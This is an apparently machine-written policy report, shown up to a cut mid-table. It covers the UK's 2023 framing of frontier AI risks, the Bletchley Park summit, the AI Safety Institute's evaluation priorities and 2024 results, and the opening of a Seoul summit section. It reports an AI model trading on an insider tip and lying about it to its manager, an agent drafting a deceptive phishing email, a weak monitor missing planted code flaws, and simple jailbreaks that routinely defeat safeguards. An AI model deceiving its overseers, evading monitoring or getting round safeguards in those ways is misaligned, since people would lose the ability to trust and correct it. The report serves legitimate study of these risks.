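# The 2023 British AI risk framing in later UK policy and international summits

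## The 2023 risk paper and what the Bletchley Park summit took from it

In October 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sorted the risks of the most advanced AI systems into societal harms, misuse and loss of control in a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit. Societal harms were the damage that can spread through ordinary use, such as unreliable information, disrupted labour markets and biased decisions. Misuse meant people using AI for harm, such as in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control meant people handing over decisions that they could not take back, or AI systems acting to reduce human control. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023.

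Much of later British policy on advanced AI dates from autumn 2023. At the summit the government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body for testing AI models and researching their risks, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Labour came to power in July 2024 and renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The documents of autumn 2023 only partly show a broad safety agenda, which weakens the common account that Labour narrowed such an agenda to security with this change.

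### A discussion paper without the force of policy

DSIT released the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) on 25 October 2023, the day before Sunak gave a speech on AI risk at the Royal Society. Officials wrote at the top of the non-binding paper that it did not represent a government policy position or the views of the eight outside experts who had commented on it. Those experts ranged from Paul Christiano, a researcher on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of inflated claims about AI. The paper's three headings organised evidence for the Bletchley Park summit, so calling them "the British position" of 2023 is a little loose. Ministers set out their actual positions in other documents that autumn, and those do not match the paper.

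Two companion reports came out with it, according to the launch press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). One drew on intelligence assessments and covered the security risks of generative AI up to 2025. The Government Office for Science wrote the other, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which has scenarios up to 2030 and a similar disclaimer about policy. The landing page for the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) also lists a further annex of 2030 scenarios, which officials added in April 2025, under Labour.

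The government used "frontier AI" to mean "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition sets no fixed size or test score, and a model that qualified in October 2023 stops qualifying once better ones appear. At the time DSIT had in mind mainly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The definition left out powerful systems with a narrower range of tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

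Before its three risk headings, the paper covers problems that could make any of the risks worse. Nobody knew how to exhaustively test a system that answers free-form requests. Simple tricks, such as prompting a model to begin its answer with a yes, often defeated the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Competing companies had too little incentive to spend on safety, and a few firms might come to dominate the market. The paper gives none of these problems its own heading, although the passage on market power lists surveillance, manipulation of consumers and the erosion of democratic norms, which would have fit well under societal harms.

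### Societal harms

The department discussed three societal harms and warned that its list was not complete. It gave most space to the information environment. Frontier AI can cheaply produce realistic content that misrepresents people and events, as well as confident-sounding falsehoods that users may pass on in good faith. Officials feared that people and institutions would make bad decisions based on false information and trust true information less. They cited a finding by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that 30% of British adults online were unsure whether what they read was true or did not consider the question. Their examples included a chatbot that suggests a toxic substance as medicine, children who come across age-restricted material, and models whose sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) pushes someone towards radical views.

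The department also warned that AI could help falsehoods spread indirectly, because fewer readers may reach the news organisations that debunk them if search engines answer with generated text. It was cautious about remedies. It considered watermarking, which marks content as machine-made, not yet reliable because users could find ways round it. Watermarking might also require new verification bodies that would give the large companies even more power. Officials conceded that many of these harms are older than AI, though AI may speed them up.

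The passage on labour market disruption is the shortest and most hedged. Economists count worker displacement among the risks of rapid AI progress, but about 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940, and the department acknowledged that new roles might again roughly offset the lost ones, as they did before 1980. It cited studies that put IT, finance and law among the most exposed sectors and education, manufacturing, agriculture and mining among the least, but it made no recommendations.

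The argument about bias and unfairness is more technical. Developers train frontier models on books and web text, and the models absorb and can magnify the stereotypes there. Removing race or gender from the data generally fails to prevent this, because a model can infer them from names, places and other details. As machine-written text fills the web, later models may learn from the biased output of earlier ones. DSIT worried most about recruitment, lending and healthcare, where people who suspect unfair treatment have little way to find out, since not even the developer can trace how the model reached its decision. Officials thought developers could reduce bias when selecting data and when training and evaluating the model. They also noted that some differences in treatment are legitimate, such as adjusting a dose of medicine for age.

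### Misuse

Misuse also had three parts: dual-use science, cyberattacks and disinformation.

"Dual-use" describes knowledge that serves both good and harmful ends. The concern was that a model that helps a student through a laboratory procedure could also help someone else develop a biological or chemical weapon. By late 2023 researchers had shown that models could explain how to obtain certain materials, troubleshoot experiments and, when connected to laboratory robots, run some of them. The UK government acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that real laboratory work remained a significant barrier, and that the studies had not compared models with an ordinary web search and so did not show how much help the models added.

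The evidence was firmer for cyberattacks, because criminals were already using AI to rewrite malware in other programming languages, imitate the voices of people their victims trusted and write convincing phishing messages. In 2023, models still gave less skilled attackers only limited help, since they often made things up. Officials expected that help to grow and thought AI systems might one day carry out attacks by themselves. They did not conclude whether attackers or defenders would gain more, but they suspected that defence might lag for a while, because repairing vulnerabilities with AI could require much more capable models than existed then.

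In the misuse part of the paper, disinformation means false information spread on purpose. The department acknowledged that it was cheap to make before AI, so the worry was more about volume, realism and targeting. Campaigners could use AI to write a separate message for each person. In the experiments on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, people trying to tell text by its large versions from human writing were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

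### Loss of control

The department described two ways people might lose control of AI, which can reinforce each other. In one, people hand control over. Organisations let AI systems make decisions because the systems are cheaper or better than human staff, users trust them too much, and taking control back becomes harder as the economy comes to depend on them. This can happen without anyone intending it. Officials compared it to climate change, which many people can see coming but cannot stop.

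In the other, AI systems actively seek influence and work against human control. DSIT reasoned that a system would need both the disposition to act this way and the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition might come from a malicious person who gives the system such an aim, or from goals its developers never intended, since many goals are easier to reach with more power and less supervision. Officials saw early signs that AI systems could develop the capabilities in three areas: manipulating people, breaking into computer systems, and copying and maintaining themselves across networks. No system in 2023 could do the last, though AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a series of steps) had managed some of the component tasks.

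The paper is most guarded about loss of control. Many experts thought it very unlikely, and some argued that discussing it distracted from present harms. Many others thought it was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. The UK government did not take a side. It called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and concluded only that all the risks needed more research, whatever their likelihood.

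### Matters that belong under more than one heading

Several topics, most clearly disinformation, fall under two of the paper's three headings. Officials discussed accidental falsehoods under societal harms and deliberate ones under misuse, with a cross-reference between the two. They did not keep the two fully separate, because the societal harms they listed include growing political division through "malicious and non-malicious mechanisms".

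DSIT's paper discusses manipulation mainly under loss of control, as a skill that an AI system might use against its overseers. Its passage on disinformation also suggests that systems which learn from millions of conversations might come to manipulate people better than any human can. In one experiment cited under loss of control, some 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. Because this finding concerns a writing tool in everyday use rather than an AI system resisting control, it would have fitted just as well into the discussion of the information environment.

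Cyberattacks come up twice, once as something criminals do with AI and once as something AI systems might do themselves. Bias is the most interesting overlap. Officials said that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Alignment, the effort to keep an AI system's goals and behaviour in line with human intentions, is otherwise discussed in connection with loss of control. The evidence for the first route to loss of control also consists of familiar, present-day harms: medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients, and recommendation systems that increased the consumption of extremist material.

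If a list of AI risks drops the societal harms heading, it still covers deliberate disinformation as misuse, but it no longer covers a chatbot's accidental falsehoods or labour market disruption. It also leaves out bias, unless bias is treated as a failure of alignment.

### The summit's scope note

The UK government had settled the summit's focus a month before the paper appeared. In its scope note, the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction, it named misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk on which the summit would "particularly focus". Misuse meant, for example, new AI capabilities helping a bad actor with biological or cyber attacks, dangerous technologies or interference with critical systems. Loss of control covered the dangers of advanced systems that ought to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

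The government gave societal risks a paragraph of their own, which opened with an assurance that it did not mean to minimise them. The examples were misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation, the same three societal harms as in the discussion paper. The government left all three to other efforts. The international ones already under way were at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum), the Council of Europe, and the G7 countries' Hiroshima AI Process. The domestic ones were the government's white paper on AI regulation and wider work across departments. The government said the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative" of these efforts, and that misuse and loss of control posed novel challenges that urgently needed an international conversation.

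This division of labour is reasonable. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, whereas the government could point to no comparable forum for AI-assisted bioweapons or loss of control. The summit was also small, with a planned limit of about 100 participants, and a two-day meeting on everything would probably have settled nothing. The domestic half of the argument was weaker. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that on 9 November, a week after the summit, the technology minister Paul Scully told Parliament that the government would publish its response to the white paper consultation by the end of the year. The process meant to deal with bias and job losses in Britain had therefore not yet produced a settled policy.

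In the same note, officials defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. By that definition bias and unemployment are safety matters, so the government was choosing among safety risks. The government also classed all misinformation as a societal risk, whereas a month later DSIT listed deliberate disinformation as misuse. The summit's scope was wider than the paper's in one respect, because it included single-purpose AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering.

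Weeks before the summit, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to extend its scope beyond frontier AI. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group that studies automated decision-making, accepted that governments should attend to national security risks, even speculative ones, but saw no need for Britain to put more weight behind "the frontier risks narrative". On the first day, trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* review, partly because it prioritised speculative future risks over existing harms.

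Societal risks were on the summit's agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme of 16 October has four roundtables on risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. Under the last, officials listed election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequalities. The programme gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the critics had influenced them. In its press release for the discussion paper, the UK government still gave societal risks less weight. It wrote that the summit would focus on misuse by non-state actors and on loss of control, and would "also include" discussion of effects on society.

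An official release from the day after the paper's launch, reposted by the website UKPOL, was less careful. In it, the government wrote that the summit would deal with frontier risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms". Read alone, that line gives the summit the same scope as the paper. The release was a summary for the press, so the scope note and the programme are better guides to what officials planned.

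### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories discussed societal risks before frontier risks. They noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They recognised the need to address fairness, bias mitigation, privacy, human rights and other issues, called all of these critically important, and welcomed efforts under way "in existing fora and other relevant initiatives".

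In a separate paragraph that follows, the signatories wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases where frontier AI may "amplify risks such as disinformation". They acknowledged the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

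The Bletchley Declaration classifies societal harms differently from the discussion paper. DSIT had treated them as one of three kinds of risk *from frontier AI*, while the signatories attached them to AI in general and reserved the frontier category for misuse and problems of control. In practice, this meant different follow-up for the two groups of risk. For the broad range of risks, the countries promised to cooperate through existing forums. For frontier risks, they promised to intensify that cooperation, both in those forums and at future AI Safety Summits, and the declaration's closing agenda is for "addressing frontier AI risk".

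The signatories treated the three societal harms differently. They included disinformation in the frontier paragraph, though only as a risk that AI amplifies, and kept bias in the general list. They left out labour market disruption, mentioning employment only as one of the areas where AI is used. For loss of control, they used the milder phrase "issues of control" and tied it to alignment, so they described systems that depart from human intent. The other half of DSIT's account, in which people gradually hand over control, is hard to find in the declaration.

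The British government proposed the distinction between frontier risks and societal risks in September, and in November the other countries signed a declaration containing a version of it. One should not read too much into single words in the declaration, because many governments worked on it, and a text that China, the United States, Brazil and Rwanda could all sign was bound to be general.

### The Chair's statement and the roundtables

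As host, the UK government published its own account, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), on 2 November. It reported that participants had found some dangers "particularly pressing", namely misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability. DSIT had also listed three kinds of risk, but with societal harms in place of leaps in capability. It had covered unpredictable progress in its chapters on what models could do, as a feature of the technology rather than a kind of risk.

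Societal risks come next in the statement. The government reported a "substantive discussion" of them, suggestions that they might themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and a range of views about what to put first. In a later passage on current risks, participants asked for false narratives in elections, crime that uses AI, inequality and discrimination to be addressed with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. The statement gives these concerns generous attention, but it separates "current" from "frontier" risks in a way that DSIT had not, since DSIT already counted a biased or unreliable frontier model as a frontier risk. The summit also grouped crime with societal risks, whereas the paper had classed voice-cloning scams and sextortion as misuse.

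The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) roundtable summaries for 1 November record more disagreement. Officials published them after discussing the points with each chair and marked them as not British policy. François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian industry minister, chaired the table on misuse, where participants judged that GPT-4 and similar systems already made it "slightly easier" for less skilled people to carry out attacks. At the table on loss of control, chaired by Josephine Teo of Singapore, participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially escape human oversight. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule out this danger in future models, and raised the possibility of restricting some aspects of development, or even pausing it. The summaries also return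 to the gradual handover of control, which the Declaration had mostly dropped. Participants said that some decisions should never go to an AI system and that societies should work out how to avoid overreliance.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute chaired the table on society. Her group used the strongest language of the day, concluding that existing frontier AI carries societal risks that amount to "an existential threat" to democracy, to human and civil rights, and to fairness and equality. The participants who used the word "existential" without reservation were therefore talking about systems that already existed, on a subject to which the hosts had given a lower priority. They wanted governments to apply their existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, and they wanted technical evaluations to include societal measures and look at how people use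 a model in practice. The published description of this table omits the word "bias", which had been in the programme, but the omission seems to matter little, since the group raised both societal bias and fairness.

Only the group on national policy returned to all three headings that day. Led by Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, it asked policymakers to deal with present and emerging risks, including misuse, loss of control and "wider societal harms". None of the eight group summaries mentions job losses.

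Disinformation was the societal risk that the summit took up most readily. On 2 November Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a session of ministers that discussed deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and elections. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) roundtable summaries for that day, the group described significant risks from frontier AI to the information environment, noted that they were already materialising and asked for rapid action ahead of a year with many elections. The concern was mostly with actors who spread falsehoods on purpose. A week earlier, Sunak had listed disinformation in his Royal Society speech, alongside cyberattacks and fraud, among the things for which criminals could exploit AI, according to the trade publication Computer Weekly. As the overlap between the headings would suggest, a summit about misuse took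 up deliberate disinformation more readily than false information from unreliable models.

Societal risks kept a formal place in one outcome of the summit. Ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement, gives the purpose as testing models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Governments were to look for capabilities that threaten national security and public safety, and for those that may lead to "significant societal harms". The wording supports both sides of the later argument about Labour, because it included societal risks but put national security first, more than a year before AISI had "security" in its name.

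### The narrowing of 2023

The government set the summit's narrow agenda before it published the discussion paper, so strictly speaking the summit did not cut the paper down. The landing page for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction dates its first publication to 25 September 2023, and DSIT published the paper, with its fuller list of risks, on 25 October. The government took both into the summit and kept its September priorities. The team that would become AISI had been moving in the same direction. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) progress report of 7 September gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of growing danger. By the end of October the team had 11 partner organisations, in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, according to the second progress report by its chair, Ian Hogarth (2023).

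The UK government launched AISI only at the summit, and in its testing statement it described AISI's first milestone, a process for evaluating the next generation of models, as still to come. The government wrote in the Chair's statement that AISI would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control, and Scully repeated this to Parliament a week later.

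The 2023 narrowing therefore applied only to what Britain put at the centre of an international meeting, and ministers never said that others should permanently handle bias, unemployment or unreliable information. The Conservative government made this choice deliberately, nine months before Labour took office and before AISI had begun its work. It published its reasons, and other governments then endorsed a similar division in the Declaration.

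## The AI Safety Institute's first research priorities, 2023 to 2024

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government set out AISI's tasks in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper's introduction repeated the three headings of the October discussion paper, with somewhat different examples. Under societal harms it listed chatbots that encourage harmful actions, promote skewed views or give biased advice, and realistic fakes that weaken public trust in information. It no longer listed labour market disruption, although Michelle Donelan wrote in her foreword that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology.

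### Mission, functions and limits

AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This wording slightly favours research on sudden dangers, such as a model that helps people make weapons, over familiar problems such as bias in automated decisions, which officials had described at length the week before. The mission does not exclude work on bias, but it gives no reason to put it first.

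The government gave the institute three functions. AISI would evaluate what advanced AI systems can do, how well their protections hold and how they affect society. It would do basic research on AI safety, mainly on questions that companies and universities were neglecting. It would also pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public, who would take part voluntarily. As part of this, officials considered giving the public a way to report harms from AI systems already in use.

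Ministers wanted the testing done inside government because the companies that built the strongest models did most of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders could not check the results. Tests that touch on national security also require secret knowledge, and Donelan (2023) wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, that such tests could have legal consequences for private firms.

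AISI was not a regulator, would not decide what the government regulated, and was not responsible for companies' decisions to release models. It would not call any system "safe", because evaluators may miss what a model can do. It also depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Nine had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park, according to *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report by the institute's chair (Hogarth, 2024), and by February 2024 testers had begun work on unreleased models. Companies could still refuse years later. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1.

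AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the research team that Sunak's government set up earlier in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed that much.

The founding paper includes the sentence "Both AI safety and security are in scope", which Donelan repeated word for word in her letter. Officials defined AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them or leak information from them. AI safety still covered any harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, as in the summit's scope note, so a chatbot that helps a terrorist counted as a safety problem. The sentence therefore does not prove that the renaming under Labour in 2025 changed nothing. The areas that AISI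 chose to test are better evidence that it dealt with national security from the start.

### The four evaluation areas of November 2023

Officials expected the first evaluations to cover four areas, with more added later. Under *dual-use capabilities*, evaluators would measure how much AI helps malicious people with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, weapons acquisition, persuasion and large disinformation campaigns. This is the October paper's misuse category, renamed and with persuasion added.

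*Societal impacts* was the broadest area. Evaluators would investigate "biased outputs and reasoning", "systemic discrimination", psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. Officials expected existing harms to increase as AI spread, so they wanted some testing to happen after release, using incident reports and data on how people use the models. They planned to build on the work of organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Compared with the three societal harms listed in October, this area added privacy and left out jobs.

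Officials also suggested that AISI might develop "techniques to analyse training data for bias" and ways to reduce the "filter bubble" effect of personalised assistants, which can keep showing users what they already believe. They wanted better ways to measure AI's diffuse effects on society, which a test of a single model can easily miss.

Weak safeguards had no heading of their own in October, but the institute now covered them under *system safety and security*. Evaluators would examine the measures that protect a model from abuse. Determined attackers could already break safeguards or exploit poorly secured model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Tests would range from realistic attacks on whole systems to close study of single components.

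For *loss of control*, evaluators would look for abilities that could let a system escape supervision, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself without help and adapting to human attempts to intervene. They might also track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI, which could speed up progress sharply. These abilities all concern systems that act against human control. Officials proposed no test for the gradual handover of decisions that DSIT had also described, which seems hard to test for by examining one model.

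### New labels in February 2024

On 9 February 2024, UK AISI explained its testing in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The document credited the October paper with "three key risk areas: misuse, societal impacts, and autonomous systems", but that paper has no heading called autonomous systems. AISI had substituted its own label for loss of control. It also added safeguards as an area for testing. Hogarth had announced the same list four days earlier.

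| October 2023 discussion paper | November 2023 founding paper | February 2024 approach to evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse |
| Societal harms | Societal impacts | Societal impacts |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems |
| No heading; weak safeguards as a problem common to all risks | System safety and security | Safeguards |

AISI did not explain why it adopted the label "autonomous systems". One likely reason is that evaluators can test autonomy by recording which steps a model completes without help, whereas loss of control is an outcome. The content changed little. AISI still planned to test whether models could copy themselves, deceive people and create more capable models, and it still used the term "loss of control" when describing its demonstrations at the summit.

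AISI brought back the name "misuse" but narrowed the category to two workstreams, chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence, on the grounds that these could cause large-scale harm. It left out disinformation, which both 2023 papers had included in this category. It moved persuasion to autonomous systems, as something a model might do while acting on its own. Safeguards were also narrower than "system safety and security" had been, since AISI did not mention poorly secured model weights.

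The institute redefined societal impacts around the individual user. It wanted to know how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for at work and in private. The definition does not mention bias or discrimination, although the same document includes a long example of bias testing. The institute explained that it had started with significant and plausible risks for which it had the expertise or could find partners, and that it was surveying other risks.

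### How the institute tested models

AISI's simplest method was the automated capability assessment, in which evaluators asked several models the same set of questions and compared the answers. The institute called these tests "broad but shallow" and used them to decide where its experts should look more closely. In red teaming, those experts worked through scenarios in their field with a model and tried to break its safeguards.

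Human uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a person could do anyway. Researchers recruit people who resemble likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and run something close to a medical trial. Some participants use the AI model while others use existing tools such as web search, and the researchers compare how well each group completes a potentially harmful task. This comparison filled the gap in studies of biological risk that officials had admitted in October.

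For agent evaluations, testers connect a model to a "scaffold", software that lets it take actions such as running code and editing files. They then give the model a goal and check whether it succeeds without human help.

These methods suit misuse and autonomous systems better than societal impacts, because testers can score a hacking exercise or a chemistry question against a known solution. Societal effects, such as whether a chatbot makes its users more credulous, can't be scored this way, so AISI needed human participants to study them. In February 2024 it was still working out ethical oversight and data protection for that research. AISI kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and it intended to publish only some of its results.

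### The demonstrations at Bletchley Park

The UK government announced in October 2023 that its researchers would give ten-minute demonstrations at the summit on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. When UK AISI described some of the demonstrations in February 2024, it warned that they illustrated the state of the field and were not robust evaluations.

The misuse work was the most varied. Experts at Trail of Bits, a security company, split a cyberattack into separate tasks and judged how well language models did each one. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks, but they did not compare this with novices working alone. In one task, a model wrote a highly convincing fake persona for social media, and a campaigner could have produced thousands more with little effort. Researchers working with another company, Faculty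 AI, found that users could get past safeguards immediately with basic prompts. The institute's own team put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%.

To study societal harm, researchers repeated an earlier academic study of image generators with newer models, which produced better pictures but the same stereotypes. They also tested career advice by describing teenagers with various interests to a language model playing a friend, and varying the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The institute did not say how typical this example was. The design is good, though, because it shows a concrete cost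 in future earnings, which many earlier tests of bias could not.

The institute relied on partners for its research on loss of control. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instructed an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a deceptive email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research had a model run a fictional company's investments, put it under pressure and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and often lied about it when its manager asked. The institute pointed out that Apollo's case did not show how often AI systems would behave this way in real use. Redwood Research used a weaker model to check code written by a stronger one, and the weaker model missed about half of the planted flaws.

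### The test results of 2024

The institute published its first results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five language models already in public use, which it identified only by colours. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), it ran these tests in April and had tested one model before its release earlier in the year.

The cyber tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. There were 83 puzzles for secondary school pupils, 12 for university students and 10 that AISI had commissioned privately, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Testers allowed three attempts and counted one success as a pass. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles but struggled with the university ones.

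In chemistry and biology, testers asked the models more than 600 unpublished questions and gave some of them to human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each. Most of the models did about as well as the experts, most easily in basic biology. However, the human baseline was small, with only two or three experts answering in three of the four subject areas and eleven in the other.

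Three of the models attempted the agent tasks, which were mostly software engineering. AISI sorted the tasks by how long a skilled engineer would need. Two models finished between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and the third finished less than 10%. None completed a long task, which could take a person four to twenty hours. The models often planned the long tasks well but did not test their work enough or failed to correct early mistakes.

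To test safeguards, the institute asked four models openly harmful questions. Most usually refused, though one answered up to 28% of the questions in the institute's private set. Testers then applied simple attacks, and every model answered almost every question at least once in five tries. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too.

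These scores are now mainly of historical interest. UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, and that the best could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time.

The May tests covered misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards, but not societal impacts. UK AISI wrote that studying the direct effects of AI on users was also important and that it had research under way.

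At the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested two models before release. The American standards agency, NIST, published the November results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the December results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The British cyber tests had 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The scores below are for the challenges at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and they compare each model with the best of the older models tested.

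| British test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model, November | o1 | Best older model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The December comparison group was the same four models tested in November, when none scored above 36% on the cyber challenges. In December one of them reached 46%. Either the testers got more out of the same model the second time or scores vary considerably between runs, and in both cases a gap of a few points means little. The version of o1 that the testers received also had trouble using tools, and NIST warned that a better-adapted version might do better.

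Both joint exercises covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. In November the testers also examined safeguards and found that they could routinely get round them. The software tests fit best under autonomous systems, because AISI had included a model's ability to create more capable AI in that category. The British institute published no biology results from either exercise, and neither exercise tested societal impacts.

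UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, a post from November 2024, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models. Its sets of tests covered "impacts on society" as well as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents and safeguards. The institute said it could not publish everything because the results often contained sensitive material, which is a good reason to withhold a test about weapons but a weak one to withhold a test about biased career advice. It also said it focused particularly on "the gravest of risks", a narrower aim than the government had announced at Bletchley Park.

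### People and money for societal impacts

The institute put senior people in charge of societal impacts. In October 2023 the UK government announced that Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on ethics and accountability in machine learning, would help the Taskforce evaluate them. By February she was no longer a research director. Hogarth wrote that the institute would find other ways to collaborate with her, in part so that she could continue her other projects. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined to lead the societal work as one of only three research directors. This made the subject formally prominent, although the institute then had just 23 technical researchers.

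After the career advice test, AISI said it was now particularly interested in psychological and epistemic effects, meaning what AI does to people's minds and beliefs. *Should AI systems behave like people?* was its main published study of 2024 in this area. For the study, AISI and the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,583 British adults in March about human-like chatbots. In customer service, 68% wanted chatbots to make clear that they were not human. 61% objected to a chatbot expressing joy or loneliness, and 65% opposed personal relationships with AI even if these might relieve loneliness. The survey recorded people's opinions and did not measure any model's effects on its users.

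The largest sum for societal risks went to researchers outside the institute. On 22 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", the study of how institutions and infrastructure can cope with AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* presented the programme as a way to "broaden the Institute's remit". Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was to lead it with Summerfield. A suitable project might, for example, limit the spread of fake images through the platforms that carry them instead of the models that make them. UK AISI had argued in its fourth progress report that many risks would come from how people deploy a model, not from the model itself, so it also needed to ask whether society was resilient.

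Labour kept the programme and opened its first phase on 15 October 2024, three months after taking office. The phase was worth £4 million and would fund about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, ministers said the research would target deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks and unexpected AI failures in sectors such as finance. They tied the grants more closely to economic growth than Donelan had, and argued that public trust would speed up AI adoption in the country.

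The institute's call for applications, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, listed more topics, including education, healthcare, AI agents that interact with one another, and "labour market transformation". Job disruption, which had been missing from all four evaluation areas, was thus again a subject that outside researchers could propose. AISI also went beyond societal harms and invited work on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack.

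The £8.5 million in grants was about a twelfth of the £100 million that the Taskforce started with. The comparison is rough, because the Taskforce had other duties besides safety and the grants came on top of Summerfield's work inside the institute. It suggests that societal harms were a real but minor part of the programme under both governments. The timetable in UK AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* gives 5 February 2025 as the planned start of the funding period. The institute announced the 20 recipients on 3 April, according to its list of posts, seven weeks after it became the AI Security Institute.

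## Severe risks in the Seoul summit documents, May 2024

Donelan announced the grants for systemic safety at the second AI summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The agreements governments and companies reached there deal mostly with "severe risks", meaning dangers grave enough to call for agreed thresholds. Ministers described two such risks, which correspond to misuse and loss of control in DSIT's October 2023 paper. They did not describe any societal harm as a severe risk.

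### Four documents and their signatories

The summit produced three agreements between governments and one set of promises by companies, none of them legally binding. The same governments signed the Declaration and the Statement of Intent, while the other two documents each have their own signatories.

| Document | Signed by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals |
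| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May (annex to the Declaration) | The same ten countries and the European Union | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
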